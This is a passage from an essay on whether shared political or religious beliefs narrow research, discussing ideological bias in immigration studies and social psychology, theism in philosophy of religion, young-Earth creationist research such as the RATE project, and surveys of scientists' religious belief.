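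Statisticians call it suppression when one variable hides the effect of another. *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* quotes Auspurg and Brüderl's warning that suppression is rare and that, without a theoretical reason to expect it, an apparent case often means the model is wrong. Borjas and Breznau's reason for adjusting for discipline is that disciplines teach different methods and may also shape people's politics. But that does not explain why discipline should hide the effect of politics instead of exaggerating it.

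The other objection concerns how Borjas and Breznau sorted teams into disciplines. Many teams were mixed, so the categories included combinations, such as three-person teams made up mainly of sociologists but led by a political scientist. The adjustment compares teams only with others in the same category, so a team alone in its category contributes nothing to the estimated effect of politics. Auspurg and Brüderl found four such teams, with 80 estimates between them, and these happened to contradict the ideology hypothesis. When they changed the categories so that the four teams counted, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

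They also report that the effect disappears if one measures the results and weights the teams as the 2022 study did. They ran 84 versions of the analysis, and politics had a significant effect in only three, all close to the original analysis. Borjas and Breznau had found an effect in 88 percent of their own 883 versions, though by a lenient standard of significance. Both counts depend on which versions the researchers chose to run, so they are little evidence of how likely the effect is to be real.

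Borjas and Breznau replied in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026) that the charge of a coding error is false and that nothing in the comment requires them to change their conclusions. In a June 2026 version, they also noted that their critics have checked more than ten studies and found fault with every one, which Breznau and Borjas take as a possible sign of bias. It may be one, but it doesn't affect whether the four teams counted.

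In their defence, the gap stayed significant when they classified teams only by the lead researcher's discipline, at 0.068 with a standard error of 0.028. This simpler scheme should leave fewer teams in a category of their own, but it keeps the measure of results and the weights that Auspurg and Brüderl dispute. Whether the original categories were a mistake or just a debatable choice, the evidence for an effect is weak if four of the 71 teams can decide whether it is significant.

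Auspurg and Brüderl have not shown that politics made no difference, either, because an experiment with only nine anti-immigration teams could easily miss a modest effect. *The new rule in economics* (2026), a post on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, mocks the reply for marking results as significant at the 20 percent level, when the usual standard is 5 percent. But the post also sensibly notes that even an estimate one standard error from zero is some evidence of an effect's direction, provided nobody selected it for being that far from zero. That would make the unadjusted gap of 0.05 a weak hint that politics mattered.

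Even if Borjas and Breznau are right, politics explains little of the disagreement. Their main model accounts for about 7 percent of the variation in the estimates, and that includes the adjustments for discipline and experience. The experiment also tests only part of the first premise of the argument against uniform communities. The teams could not choose their hypothesis, so the experiment cannot show whether people with different politics would have thought of different ones.

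### Politics in social psychology

In *Political diversity will improve social psychological science* (2015), Duarte and colleagues focused more on which questions researchers ask. They argued that academic psychology had lost nearly all its political diversity in fifty years, and that liberal values had become embedded in its research. One of their examples is a study of people who deny "environmental realities". One item on its questionnaire was that the earth has plenty of natural resources if we learn how to develop them. The researchers counted agreement as denial, though an optimist about technology could agree without denying any fact. If a few such optimists had worked in the department, someone would probably have questioned the item.

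The journal published 33 commentaries, most of them quite supportive, according to a summary of the authors' response on the website of Heterodox Academy, which campaigns for a wider range of viewpoints in universities. In that response, *It may be harder than we thought* (2015), Duarte and his co-authors reported near-universal agreement that the field is politically uniform and that this sometimes harms it. Most disagreement was about whether adding conservatives would help.

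Binning and Sears (2015), in *On the history of political diversity in social psychology*, argued that there was no great political shift to explain, because the branch of the field concerned with political issues had defined social problems from a liberal perspective since at least the 1930s. They accepted that a lack of ideological diversity can cause many of the problems Duarte described, but thought that ethnic and racial diversity was more urgent. They also suggested that the problems look smaller when social psychology is considered alongside other social sciences. This is a good objection, because economists and political scientists can criticise an assumption that all social psychologists share, if they read the work.

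In *Is Research in Social Psychology Politically Biased?* (2018), Orly Eitan and colleagues tried to measure the bias by examining summaries of research in the field. They found that the summaries described conservatives more negatively than liberals and more often treated conservatism as what needed explaining. This supports Duarte's description of the field, though the negative descriptions could also be accurate.

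In *Is the Political Slant of Psychology Research Related to Scientific Replicability?* (2020), Diego Reinero and colleagues examined 194 psychology articles whose findings other researchers had tried to replicate. Raters from across the political spectrum judged whether each article leaned liberal or conservative. Liberal findings replicated about as well as conservative ones, although the team found modest evidence that findings with a strong slant in either direction replicated less well.

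This is reassuring about the quality of the experiments, but it does not address Duarte's complaint about the questions. If a questionnaire scores optimism about technology as denial, a second team using the same questionnaire will probably get the same result, and a replication cannot reveal the studies that nobody ran.

There is better evidence that politics affects what researchers accept, because experimenters can randomly vary a study's conclusion and keep everything else the same. Borjas and Breznau describe an experiment by Abramowitz and colleagues, who asked psychologists to review a manuscript about student activists who had occupied a campus building. Each reviewer saw one of two versions, which differed only in whether the activists had higher or lower well-being than other students. Left-leaning psychologists rated the manuscript more highly when the activists had higher well-being.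 Finseraas and colleagues later ran a similar experiment on Norwegian researchers, who thought a study's design was better when its conclusion suited the liberal left. Such preferences would not cancel out in a field where nearly all reviewers lean the same way.

### Belief and arguments about God

When David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed philosophers in 2020, about 67 percent accepted or leaned towards atheism and about 19 percent theism. But among philosophers of religion in their 2009 survey, 72 percent were theists and 19 percent atheists, though there were only 47 of them. Kirk Lougheed has argued that philosophy of religion should diversify.

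Philosophers of religion may believe in God more often than other philosophers because they know something the others do not, or because they were believers before they began. Going by the 2009 figures, a theist would have to be about 19 times as likely as an atheist to specialise in philosophy of religion for selection to explain the whole difference. That ratio is high but not absurd, since a devout student has an obvious reason to spend her career on arguments about God, while many atheists presumably regard the question as settled and prefer to study something else. In interviews and written surveys, philosophers of religion often say that faith drew them to the subject.

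In *Diagnosing Bias in Philosophy of Religion*, Paul Draper and Ryan Nichols (2013) thought the field was in poor health, whatever the reason for its membership. They complained that it was too partisan, polemical and narrow, and that philosophers often judged its work by religious rather than philosophical standards. They blamed cognitive biases and the influence of religious groups on their members. A philosopher whose friends, family and sometimes employer all share her faith has a lot to lose if she is convinced by an argument against it.

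Some researchers have tested whether religious belief predicts how philosophers judge arguments. Helen De Cruz and Johan De Smedt (2016), in *How Do Philosophers Evaluate Natural Theological Arguments?*, asked philosophers to rate well-known arguments for and against the existence of God. Theists tended to rate the arguments for higher, and atheists the arguments against. Kevin Tobia (2016), in *Does Religious Belief Infect Philosophical Analysis?*, tested philosophers and theologians and concluded that their religious commitments affected their analysis.

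Ratings that track belief are not necessarily a sign of bias. A philosopher who rates an argument for God highly may be a theist because that argument convinced her. It can also be rational to judge an argument partly by its conclusion. The premises of a valid argument cannot all be true unless its conclusion is. To be consistent, an atheist who thinks there is a 5 percent chance that God exists must therefore give the premises of any valid argument for God at most a 5 percent chance of all being true. A theist who puts the chance that God exists at 90 percent can consistently find the same premises quite plausible.

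A fairer test would have participants judge something that doesn't depend on whether the conclusion is true, such as whether the premises, if true, would establish it. Researchers could also ask philosophers about their beliefs when they enter graduate school and again ten years later. If nearly all the theists in philosophy of religion were already theists at the start, selection would explain why they are the majority. That majority could still be harmful, since a field made up mostly of believers could overlook the same objections regardless of when its members came to believe.

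### Monkeys with names

The primatologist Frans de Waal suggested that religion helped shape his field. In *The Ape and the Sushi Master* (2001), he contrasted Western researchers with the group that Kinji Imanishi led in Japan from the late 1940s. Imanishi and his students named individual monkeys and followed families over generations. They were also willing to say that monkeys might have culture, meaning habits that animals learn from one another. In 1953 they saw a young female called Imo washing the sand off sweet potatoes, and other monkeys on her island gradually took up the habit. Many Western scientists at the time thought that naming animals was sentimental and that only humans had culture.

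De Waal thought different religious legacies were partly responsible. In Christianity, humans have a soul and are set apart from animals. In Buddhism, a human can be reborn as an animal or the reverse, so the line between the two matters less. On this view, a Japanese researcher did not have to overcome anything to treat a monkey as an individual with a history.

The contrast in methods is well documented, but the religious explanation is much less certain. The two traditions also differed in other ways. Japan has its own wild monkeys, for example, and Imanishi's group put out food for them, which made individuals easier to recognise. Western views also varied. Charles Darwin had argued in the nineteenth century that human and animal minds differ only in degree, and in 1960 Jane Goodall, who grew up in a Christian family in England, began naming the chimpanzees she studied. The explanation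 is also hard to test, because the cultural legacy of religion is supposed to affect even researchers who have no religious beliefs.

De Waal may well be right that Japanese researchers found it easier to start working this way. Western primatologists later adopted the same methods without adopting Buddhist beliefs, and they now routinely identify individual animals and write about animal culture. If religion did matter here, it affected who thought of the approach first much more than who could use it once the results were known.

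## Young-Earth creationist research

Many young-Earth creationist researchers have to sign a creed, so we know which background belief they share and can see what they do when strong evidence conflicts with it. It is hard to tell whether Christianity affected Western primatologists, partly because none of them had to sign one.

### Institutes, journals and statements of faith

The Creation Research Society, an American association, has published a peer-reviewed quarterly since 1964. According to *Creationist finances* (Lippard, 2007), its voting members need at least a master's degree in a scientific field, and every member has to agree with its statement of belief. The statement (Creation Research Society, 2021) commits them to believing that everything the Bible asserts was historically and scientifically true as first written, that God directly created all the basic types of living things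 in one week, and that Noah's flood covered the world. It gives no age for the Earth, but people who read the genealogies in Genesis as plain history usually arrive at about 6,000 years.

Staff and trustees of the Institute for Creation Research, founded in 1970, must sign a statement of faith every year, according to Palmyria's *Tenets Of The Institute for Creation Research*. Answers in Genesis, founded by Ken Ham, runs a Creation Museum and a full-size Noah's ark in Kentucky, and hires only people who sign its own statement. Under that statement, no evidence from any field "can be valid if it contradicts the scriptural record", as quoted in Physics Today's *Media coverage of Kentucky "Noah's ark" emphasizes science facts* (2016).

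For anyone who believes that Scripture teaches a young Earth, this clause amounts to a prior of one, which no evidence can lower. A geologist might still sign while privately thinking there is a 10 percent chance that the Earth is old. But if her doubts grew until she could no longer sign, she would have to leave, and only signatories would remain. The institute's position would therefore stay the same even if many of its members changed their minds.

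Peer review at these organisations can be strict. The International Conference on Creationism has met every four or five years since 1986. Its *Author Instruction Manual and Style Guide* (2026) says that two or three reviewers read each paper without knowing who wrote it, and that fewer than half of the proposals for full papers have led to an accepted manuscript. Its *Aims & Scope* adds that all the papers are written from a young-Earth perspective. Answers in Genesis started the *Answers Research Journal* in 2008. Ham said that creationists needed it because other journals refused anything openly about creation. Slate published the journal's instructions, which told authors to ask themselves whether their work was "formulated within a young-earth, young-universe framework". Burke reported that the instructions also discouraged using non-creationist reviewers.

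Reviewers who share a belief can still catch a mistake in the arithmetic or ask for more samples. But suppose an author argues that an unknown process must have cooled a body of granite, because otherwise the granite could not have solidified in the time since the Flood. An outsider would suggest that the granite is older. If none of the reviewers can suggest this, nobody examines the weakest premise in the paper.

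### The RATE project

Radiometric dating relies on radioactive atoms decaying at a steady rate, and standard results make the Earth about 4.6 billion years old. In July 1997 a group of young-Earth creationists met in San Diego to reconcile such results with Genesis. The Institute for Creation Research and the Creation Research Society sponsored their eight-year project, called RATE (Radioisotopes and the Age of the Earth). A progress report by Vardiman, Austin and colleagues (2003), *Radioisotopes and the Age of the Earth*, lists seven investigators from the institute, two Christian colleges and Los Alamos National Laboratory. The institute contributed $250,000 and donors gave more than $1 million, according to a critical review by Isaac (2007), *Assessing the RATE Project*. Isaac, a physicist, was the director of the American Scientific Affiliation, an association of Christians in science.

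Creationists had traditionally argued that a rock might contain daughter atoms from the start, or that atoms might have moved in and out of it since. If so, much less decay had taken place than geologists thought. At its first meeting, the RATE group chose instead to explore whether decay had once been much faster. It then planned thirteen experiments and wrote down what it expected from them. Some of these expectations read like conclusions. For example, the helium experiment was to supply data "on which to base a claim" that rocks contain too much helium to be millions of years old. Others were more open, such as those for a study of whether a certain kind of radiation damage occurs only in rocks that God created directly or also in rocks from the Flood.

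The helium experiment used zircons, small crystals that contain uranium, which produces helium as it decays. The helium gradually leaks out, but some zircons from New Mexico had kept up to 58 percent of the helium that 1.5 billion years of decay would produce. The physicist Russell Humphreys used laboratory measurements of the leak rate to calculate that the helium had been leaking for only 4,000 to 14,000 years. Isaac objected that the laboratory measured the leak in a vacuum, and that helium can leak a thousand times more slowly in the ground. *Helium Diffusion in Zircon*, from Reasons to Believe, a Christian group that accepts an old Earth, adds that the calculation was too simple because some of the helium atoms in a crystal escape more easily than others.

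Steven Austin dated a sheet of once-molten rock in the Grand Canyon using four pairs of parent and daughter isotopes. The ages ranged from 842 million to 1,375 million years, and Vardiman and colleagues argued that only changing decay rates could explain the disagreement. The ages do disagree, but the highest is only 1.6 times the lowest. If the rock were 6,000 years old, even the lowest age would be too high by a factor of 140,000. One pair also gave almost the same age for whole pieces of rock as for separate minerals, 1,055 and 1,059 million years.

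The group also found traces of carbon-14 in diamonds. Carbon-14 halves every 5,730 years, so none should survive from hundreds of millions of years ago. The diamonds contained about a thousandth of the level in living things today, which takes about ten halvings, or 57,000 years. This was still roughly ten times too old for Genesis. John Baumgardner, another member of the group, therefore proposed that the ratio of carbon-14 to ordinary carbon was about 500 times lower before the Flood. The diamonds would then need only one halving to reach the measured level, making them less than 6,000 years old. Isaac thinks the carbon-14 came from contamination or from nuclear reactions in the rock.

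There was still evidence that a great deal of decay had happened. When a uranium atom splits, it leaves a microscopic trail in the crystal around it, and these trails cannot be left over from before the crystal formed. The group counted them and found more than 500 million years' worth of decay at today's rates. Isaac quoted key passages of the group's 2005 final report on an email list, and a reply by Freeman (2006), *Re: RATE Vol. II*, reproduces them. In them, the group called the evidence for massive decay "overwhelming", acknowledged that many creationists had denied or ignored it, and accepted that billions of years' worth had occurred over the Earth's history. Because the group believed the Earth was young, it concluded that "the only remaining avenue" was to question whether decay rates had been constant. It placed one burst of faster decay in the first three days of creation and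 another during the Flood.

Decay in the second burst had to run 500 million times faster than now to fit 500 million years' worth into the year of the Flood. The National Center for Science Education notes that Larry Vardiman had already written in 2000 that the resulting heat might vaporise the oceans and melt parts of the Earth's crust. The radiation would also have endangered everyone on the ark, partly because living bodies contain radioactive potassium. The RATE group suggested that people and animals might have had no radioactive potassium in their bodies before the Flood. It listed both problems as unsolved, but cited the survival of Noah's family as biblical evidence that heat had not been a problem.

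The Institute for Creation Research's summary, *The RATE Project*, gives five conclusions. The last two are that creation and the Flood really happened and that Scripture is scientifically reliable. Anyone who signed the institute's statement of faith had agreed to both before the project began.

### Why the decay rate gave way

A calculation with invented numbers shows how holding one belief fixed makes evidence change other beliefs instead. Suppose someone thinks there is only a one in a million chance that radioactive decay was ever hundreds of millions of times faster than it is now. She then learns that rocks contain 500 million years' worth of decay at today's rates, so either the Earth is old or the rates changed. If she started out 99 percent sure that the Earth is young, her probability for a young Earth should fall to about one in 10,000, because she had thought an old Earth, at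 1 percent, much more likely than a change in the rates. If she started out completely certain that the Earth is young, she has to become certain that the rates changed, though she had thought this almost impossible.

The RATE group would not revise its belief in a young Earth, so it revised other beliefs to fit the evidence. It gave up the old creationist view that little decay had occurred, and then constant decay rates and the normal physics of cooling. These are large concessions, and Loechelt writes that many young-Earth creationists now accept billions of years' worth of decay. Freeman, a psychologist, called the project an example of the dangers of research in which nobody seriously considers rejecting the main hypothesis.

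Other scientists also protect a theory from conflicting evidence by changing another assumption. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and proposed an unseen planet. In 1846 they looked where the calculations put it and found Neptune. Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, and some astronomers proposed another planet, which they never found. Einstein's theory eventually explained Mercury's orbit, and astronomers accepted it in place of Newton's. A community unwilling to give up Newton's theory would have had to reject this explanation and keep looking for one that fit Newton's.

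Creationists have been looking for a way to remove the heat for more than twenty years. Humphreys first proposed that an expansion of space had cooled the rocks. He later admitted that the universe would have had to double in size during the Flood, and that the animals on the ark would have frozen because everything would have cooled equally. Humphreys (2018), *New mechanism for accelerated removal of excess radiogenic heat*, instead treats space as a thin fabric inside a larger four-dimensional space. In this account, heat radiation leaked out of the fabric when God opened the heavens. The leak depends on the fourth power of temperature, so lava at 1,500 kelvin would lose heat 625 times as fast as an animal at 300. This solves the problem of the frozen animals, and Humphreys thinks it also helps explain some geological puzzles, such as how heat flow varies over the Earth's surface. But he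 takes the idea that space is a material partly from biblical verses in which the heavens tear or wear out, and nobody has observed heat leaving space.

William Worraker, writing in *Answers Research Journal* in 2023, considered a different source of heat, the molten rock that formed the ocean floors and the great lava fields. According to Sun and Shield's *Heat caused by a world-wide flood* (2023), he concluded that no known natural process could have removed this heat in the time the Bible allows. In a longer quotation in The Panda's Thumb's *Creationist Paper on Heat Problems Associated with Genesis Flood* (2023), he argues that God promised to keep Noah alive, so temperatures must have stayed within what living things can bear, and the only real problem is that we don't yet understand how. He thought supernatural processes were very likely involved. The Natural Historian's *Divine Intervention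 in Geology* (2024) calls such appeals to miracles the "death knell" of creationism as a science, because they replace testable claims.

### Disagreements among creationists

Creationists who agree about the age of the Earth disagree about much else. Many believe in catastrophic plate tectonics, in which the continents moved apart within months during the Flood. Supporters of Walt Brown's hydroplate theory think that water burst out from chambers under the crust. Real Science Radio, which supports Brown's theory, attacks the first group in *RSR Answers the HPT CRUST Heat Problem* for relying on miracles, both to move the plates and to remove the heat. Creationists also disagree about which rock layers the Flood laid down, though according to Mogk (2023), in *The Proceedings of the Ninth International Conference on Creationism*, most include at least everything from the Cambrian to the Cretaceous.

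Another dispute concerns "created kinds", the basic types of living things that God is supposed to have made. Creationists allow species to change within a kind, so that lions and house cats might share an ancestor, but they have to decide where each kind ends. The decision matters most for fossils that resemble both humans and apes. Todd Wood, a creationist biologist, has argued that *Homo naledi*, a small-brained species from South Africa, was human, while other creationists have called it an ape. Wood (2023), in *Coming up at the International Conference on Creationism*, describes testing the idea that a handful of traits can identify humans, and says that it "didn't fare well". Creationists do, then, test their ideas about where the line falls, but none of their rival answers allows humans and apes to share an ancestor, which is how most biologists would explain why the line is hard to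 draw.

This variety has produced some real observations. In Whitmore (2018), *Preface*, the geologist John Whitmore recalls learning that samples of the Coconino Sandstone contained ooids, small round grains that usually form in shallow water. Most geologists think the Coconino began as desert dunes, so the grains need explaining, although wind can blow them inland from a shore. A geology department might well benefit from someone who looks for such evidence. But if water did lay down part of the Coconino, geologists would only have to revise the history of that formation. Creationists have not produced a dating method that gives an age of 6,000 years and that other geologists can use. According to Isaac, only the helium evidence, one of RATE's four main lines of evidence for a young Earth, gave an age of that order.

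### The same facts and different assumptions

Creationists have a standard reply to this, which visitors to the Creation Museum meet in the first exhibit. In *What's the Best "Proof" of Creation?* (2010), Ham argues that creationists and evolutionists have the same fossils, rocks and stars but start from different presuppositions, which people assume but cannot prove. On this view, the evidence cannot settle the dispute because each side interprets it through its own presuppositions.

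Much of this is true. Evidence bears on a hypothesis only through background assumptions, as Longino argued about stone tools, and nobody can go back and watch a rock form. Geologists also judge awkward results by what they already believe. Isaac attributed the carbon-14 in diamonds to contamination or stray nuclear reactions, and a creationist could fairly say that he would have been slower to do so if he had not already thought diamonds were old.

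People can test an assumption by working out what else would follow from it. If radioactive decay had once run 500 million times faster, the heat should have melted the Earth's crust. The crust did not melt, which is strong evidence against faster decay. The RATE group did not dispute the calculation, but proposed a second unknown process, unnecessary if decay rates are constant, that had to cool the rocks without freezing the sea.

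Geologists also do not start from a fixed age of the Earth, as creationists do. Vardiman and colleagues write that estimates were growing even before the discovery of radioactivity, because evolution needed the time, but the best-known estimate of the period was shrinking. In 1862 Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was between 20 and 400 million years old. By 1897 he had narrowed the range to 20 to 40 million, which was awkward for Darwin's followers. Radiometric dating then raised the figure more than a hundredfold, and geologists accepted it.

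Some religious geologists gave up the Flood as an explanation, so starting beliefs do not decide what a geologist concludes. Adam Sedgwick, a clergyman and president of the Geological Society of London, had believed that Noah's flood laid down the gravels scattered over much of Europe. He publicly withdrew this view in 1831, decades before Darwin published his theory. Duff (2015) points out in *Reflections on a Young Earth Creationist' Approach to Scientific Apologetics* that most Christians who work in science today accept an old Earth. Even the RATE group agreed with secular geologists about how much radioactive decay had occurred. The disagreement about the Earth's age is so stubborn because young-Earth creationists have ruled out changing their minds about it. Whether secular scientists rule out anything as firmly, such as supernatural causes, is a separate question.

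### Wise, Morton and Ross

Kurt Wise earned his doctorate in palaeontology at Harvard under the evolutionary biologist Stephen Jay Gould. In an essay for *In Six Days* (1999), he described going through a Bible as a teenager and cutting out every verse he would have to reject if evolution were true. By the end he could not pick the book up without it falling apart, so he gave up evolution. He thought there were scientific reasons to believe in a young Earth, but he wrote that if all the evidence in the universe turned against creationism, he would be the first to admit it and would still be a creationist, because of what Scripture seemed to say.

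People often quote this as an admission of closed-mindedness, and in a sense it is. Wise also distinguishes what the evidence supports from what he believes, which seems to have made him more candid than many of his colleagues. Someone whose conclusion does not depend on the evidence has less reason to misdescribe it. In 1995 Wise told other creationists that some fossils, such as the mammal-like reptiles, were good evidence for evolution.

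Glenn Morton, an oil-industry geophysicist who published more than twenty items in the Creation Research Society's quarterly, had abandoned his belief in a young Earth by the mid-1990s, though he remained a Christian. In his work interpreting seismic data, which show buried layers of rock, he kept seeing features that a single year of flooding could not have made. In *Why I Left Young-Earth Creationism*, he described asking friends in the oil industry who had studied under staff of the Institute for Creation Research whether anything they had learned there against standard geology had turned out to be true. None could name anything. His friends were a small, hand-picked sample, but oil companies have good reason to want an accurate account of where rocks came from, and they would presumably use flood geology if it helped them find oil.

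Marcus Ross stayed a young-Earth creationist while doing conventional science. He earned his doctorate at the University of Rhode Island in 2006 with a thesis on mosasaurs, marine reptiles that disappeared about 65 million years ago, though he believed that the Earth was at most 10,000 years old. *The New York Times* reported in 2007 that his supervisor considered the work impeccable, and that Ross described palaeontology and Scripture as separate paradigms and placed the thesis in the first. He accepted the standard dates for the thesis without believing them, much as an engineer uses Newton's mechanics while knowing it isn't exactly true.

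Some geologists found this dishonest. Scientific American's *Methodology versus beliefs* argues that it need not be, since all scientists hold some beliefs that science doesn't support, and colleagues can check the work a person presents as science but not his private beliefs. If Ross could do good work from premises he thought false, an atheist could presumably work from a believer's hypothesis. But his thesis suggests a limit to what a department gains by admitting someone with an unusual worldview. As long as he worked from the standard premises, he contributed a skilled study of mosasaurs but no hypothesis that his colleagues lacked.

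Ross later helped lead a field trip at the Geological Society of America's 2010 meeting in Denver, along with Austin of the RATE project. According to an account that Scientific American quotes, the leaders pointed out signs that the rock layers had formed suddenly, but never mentioned Noah's flood or said they were creationists. Austin spoke of rocks that are "called Cambrian". About fifty people came, and many may not have realised what the leaders believed. Some were geologists who could have explained what was wrong with the idea of a worldwide flood, but nobody proposed it to them.

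## The secular majority in science

Most members of a university physics department may believe that God does not exist, but no department asks them to sign a statement saying so, and outsiders can find out only by asking. Researchers have been asking scientists about God for more than a century, and the answers have depended heavily on the wording of the question and on which scientists received it.

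### What scientists believe

In 1914 the American psychologist James Leuba sent a questionnaire to 1,000 scientists from a national directory, and about three-quarters replied. According to Brown (2003), in *The Conflict Between Religion and Science*, he asked whether they believed in a God who could be expected to answer their prayers, and specified that an answer meant more than the psychological effect of praying. Someone who believed God had made the world and then left it alone would have had to say no. About 42 percent of the scientists said yes, but only 32 percent of those the directory marked as eminent did.

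When Edward Larson and Larry Witham reused Leuba's question in 1996, 39 percent of the scientists who replied believed in such a God. Two years later they reported that only 7 percent of members of the National Academy of Sciences, who are among the most distinguished scientists in the United States, believed. According to an extract from their report in Chadwick (1998), *Scientists reject God*, 65 percent of the Academy's biologists and 79 percent of its physical scientists disbelieved outright, and most of the others were agnostic.

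These figures don't show trends reliably. Brown reconstructed Leuba's sample and found that it contained many chemists and engineers, while Larson and Witham surveyed biologists, mathematicians, physicists and astronomers. The Academy is also much more exclusive than Leuba's eminent group, which came from roughly the top fifth of the directory. Some of the apparent fall from 32 percent to 7 percent is therefore due to differences between the samples.

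Other critics object to Leuba's question itself. *Do Scientists Really Reject God*, from the National Center for Science Education, reports that when Larson and Witham asked about evolution instead, 40 percent of scientists said that God had guided or planned human origins. That is close to the 39 percent who believed in a God who answers prayer, so the wording may not have mattered much in that survey. It could matter more in the Academy, where a scientist might reject a God who answers prayer but still believe in another kind of God.

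Pew Research Center used a broader question in *Scientists and Belief* (2009), a survey of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, a large general scientific society. Pew found that 33 percent believed in God, another 18 percent believed in a universal spirit or higher power, and 41 percent believed in neither. Among the American public, the figures were 83, 12 and 4 percent.

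| Year | Scientists asked (all American) | Belief | Share who held it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1914 | Listed in a directory | A God who answers prayer | 42% |
| 1914 | Marked as eminent in the directory | A God who answers prayer | 32% |
| 1996 | Listed in a later edition | A God who answers prayer | 39% |
| 1998 | National Academy of Sciences | A God who answers prayer | 7% |
| 2009 | American Association for the Advancement of Science | God | 33% |
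| 2009 | American Association for the Advancement of Science | God or a higher power | 51% |

Scientists' religious beliefs vary even more outside the United States. *A Global Lab* (Ecklund, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) reports a survey of 9,422 biologists and physicists in eight countries and regions. In Britain, 45 percent of the scientists said they did not believe in God, compared with 18 percent of the public. France was the only place where a majority of scientists were atheists. In India 79 percent of scientists were Hindu, and in Italy 56 percent were Catholic. In Turkey 73 percent were Muslim and only 6 percent were atheists. In Hong Kong, members of the public were almost twice as likely as scientists to be atheists.

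The secular majority is found mainly in France, Britain and the leading American institutions. A scientist in Bangalore might still take seriously a hypothesis that everyone in a Paris laboratory finds absurd. This limits how much a shared lack of religious belief in one country can narrow science as a whole, though less so if people who share the Paris laboratory's views control the funding and the journals.

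### Why believers are scarce

Christians make up about 75 percent of the American public but only about 30 percent of academic scientists, according to *Are scientists biased against Christians?* (Barnes, Truong and colleagues, 2020). This may be because Christians prefer other careers, because they lose their faith along the way, or because scientists put them off. A department that wants more Christians can stop putting them off, but it can't do much about teenagers who prefer another career, such as nursing.

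Christians outnumber everyone else in the American public by three to one, but the two groups are about equal among students who major in biology. Only about a quarter of academic biologists are religious at all, so Christians are outnumbered there by at least three to one. If nobody changed religion and no scientists came from abroad, Christians would be a third as likely as other Americans to major in biology, and those who did would be at most a third as likely as their non-Christian classmates to become academic biologists. Both assumptions are false, and 42 percent of the scientists in the American part of Ecklund's survey came from abroad. Even so, this rough arithmetic suggests that much of the sorting takes place before students meet a professor who could discourage them.

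Some of the later sorting is also voluntary. Barnes and colleagues cite research finding that Christians are more attracted to helping professions and that Christian parents are especially keen for their children to become doctors. A biology degree is a normal route into medicine.

There is less evidence that studying science makes people lose their faith. Barnes and colleagues cite a finding that biology students do not become less religious during their degrees. Ecklund and Christopher Scheitle surveyed 1,646 scientists at 21 elite American universities, with a response rate of nearly 75 percent, according to the University at Buffalo (2007). They found that the best predictor of scientists' religiosity was how religious their childhood homes had been. This fits the idea that children from less religious homes are more likely to become scientists, but some scientists from devout homes may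 still have lost their faith at college.

Leuba thought scientists lost their faith as they came to see fixed laws everywhere. He reasoned that physicists could still see God at work in living things and the mind, but biologists and psychologists could not. His survey seemed to support this: 44 percent of physical scientists believed in God, but only 31 percent of biologists. In Larson and Witham's 1996 survey, however, physicists and astronomers were the least religious group, with 22 percent believing in God. The categories changed between the surveys, but if the content of biology were what undermined belief, it is hard to see why physicists would have become less religious than biologists.

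Barnes and colleagues tested for discouragement with two experiments in which biology professors rated a fictional PhD applicant. In the first, 494 professors saw a student who had been president of a Christian, atheist or activities association. Her grades, research experience and references were the same in every version. On average, the professors rated all three versions about equally competent, hireable and likeable. Atheist professors rated the atheist student as more competent than the Christian, but did not rate the Christian significantly below the president of the activities association.

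In the second experiment, 261 professors each rated a student who had volunteered either on a mission trip with Campus Crusade for Christ, an evangelical organisation, or on a service trip with the UN children's charity UNICEF. They rated the missionary lower on every scale, including by 0.41 standard deviations on hireability. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of the UNICEF volunteer would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the missionary about 61 percent of the time for hireability and about 67 percent for likeability, compared with 50 percent if there were no bias.

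This is reasonable evidence of a penalty for evangelicals, although fewer than 7 percent of the professors invited took part. The applications also differed in more than religion. One of the missionary's references emphasised her faith, while the UNICEF volunteer's emphasised her commitment to service, and a professor might dislike the idea of a student trying to convert colleagues. Christian professors marked the missionary down for hireability and competence about as much as atheists did, so a preference among atheists for people like themselves does not fully explain the penalty. Perhaps both groups suspected her of rejecting evolution, though nothing in her application indicated this.

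In a similar experiment, students at a Christian university rated the applicants. According to *Analysis of Religious Bias among Christian Students in Science*, they did not penalise a Christian applicant and may have slightly favoured one.

Believers may also stay out of science because they expect worse treatment than they would get. Barnes and colleagues surveyed 664 biology students at a large American university, and 52 percent disagreed with the statement that discrimination against Christians is not a problem in science. A student who expects discrimination might never apply, and an experiment on applications can't measure that effect.

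Scientists who welcome religious colleagues often expect them to keep religion out of their work. *Religious Representation in Science*, from 2026, describes interviews with 53 biologists and physicists at leading universities in the United States, Mexico and South Africa. Most were open to religious people in science on this condition, which the paper calls "safe siloing". In Rice University's *New research shows the hidden challenges facing religious scientists*, Elaine Howard Ecklund, one of the researchers, suggests that the expectation may be part of academic science itself, because it appeared in all three countries despite their different religious histories.

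The condition that believers keep their religious beliefs out of their scientific work matters to the argument against uniform communities, because a department could then hire a dozen believers without gaining a single hypothesis. Marcus Ross, who wrote a conventional thesis on mosasaurs, is an extreme example. The condition is also easier to defend in some subjects than in others. *The Faith Factor* (Rainero, Stolz and Luijkx, 2026), a study of research on whether modern societies become less religious, found that religious scholars reported less evidence for the decline than secular scholars did. A department of secular sociologists might therefore miss something that believers would notice. The condition seems easier to defend in physics and geology, but each had a dispute in the twentieth century in which scientists resisted a hypothesis partly because it reminded them of religion.

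### A universe with a beginning

In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Belgian physicist and Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had expanded from a "primeval atom". Many astronomers disliked the idea of a beginning. In *Georges Lemaître and Fred Hoyle*, Holder (2012) suggests that they feared a universe with a beginning would need a creator.

Three physicists at Cambridge, Fred Hoyle, Hermann Bondi and Thomas Gold, published an alternative in 1948. In their steady-state theory, the universe has no beginning and on a large scale has always looked as it does now. Galaxies move apart, but new matter appears in the gaps and forms new galaxies. The theory needed only about one new hydrogen atom per litre of space every 500 billion years, far too little to detect.

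In a book based on his 1950 radio talks, Hoyle called religion a blind attempt to escape from our dreadful situation. He associated the steady-state theory with atheism and admitted an emotional preference for it, but said this preference had no bearing on whether people should accept the theory. In his 1948 paper, he objected that a creation in the past would mean explaining what we observe by "causes unknown to science".

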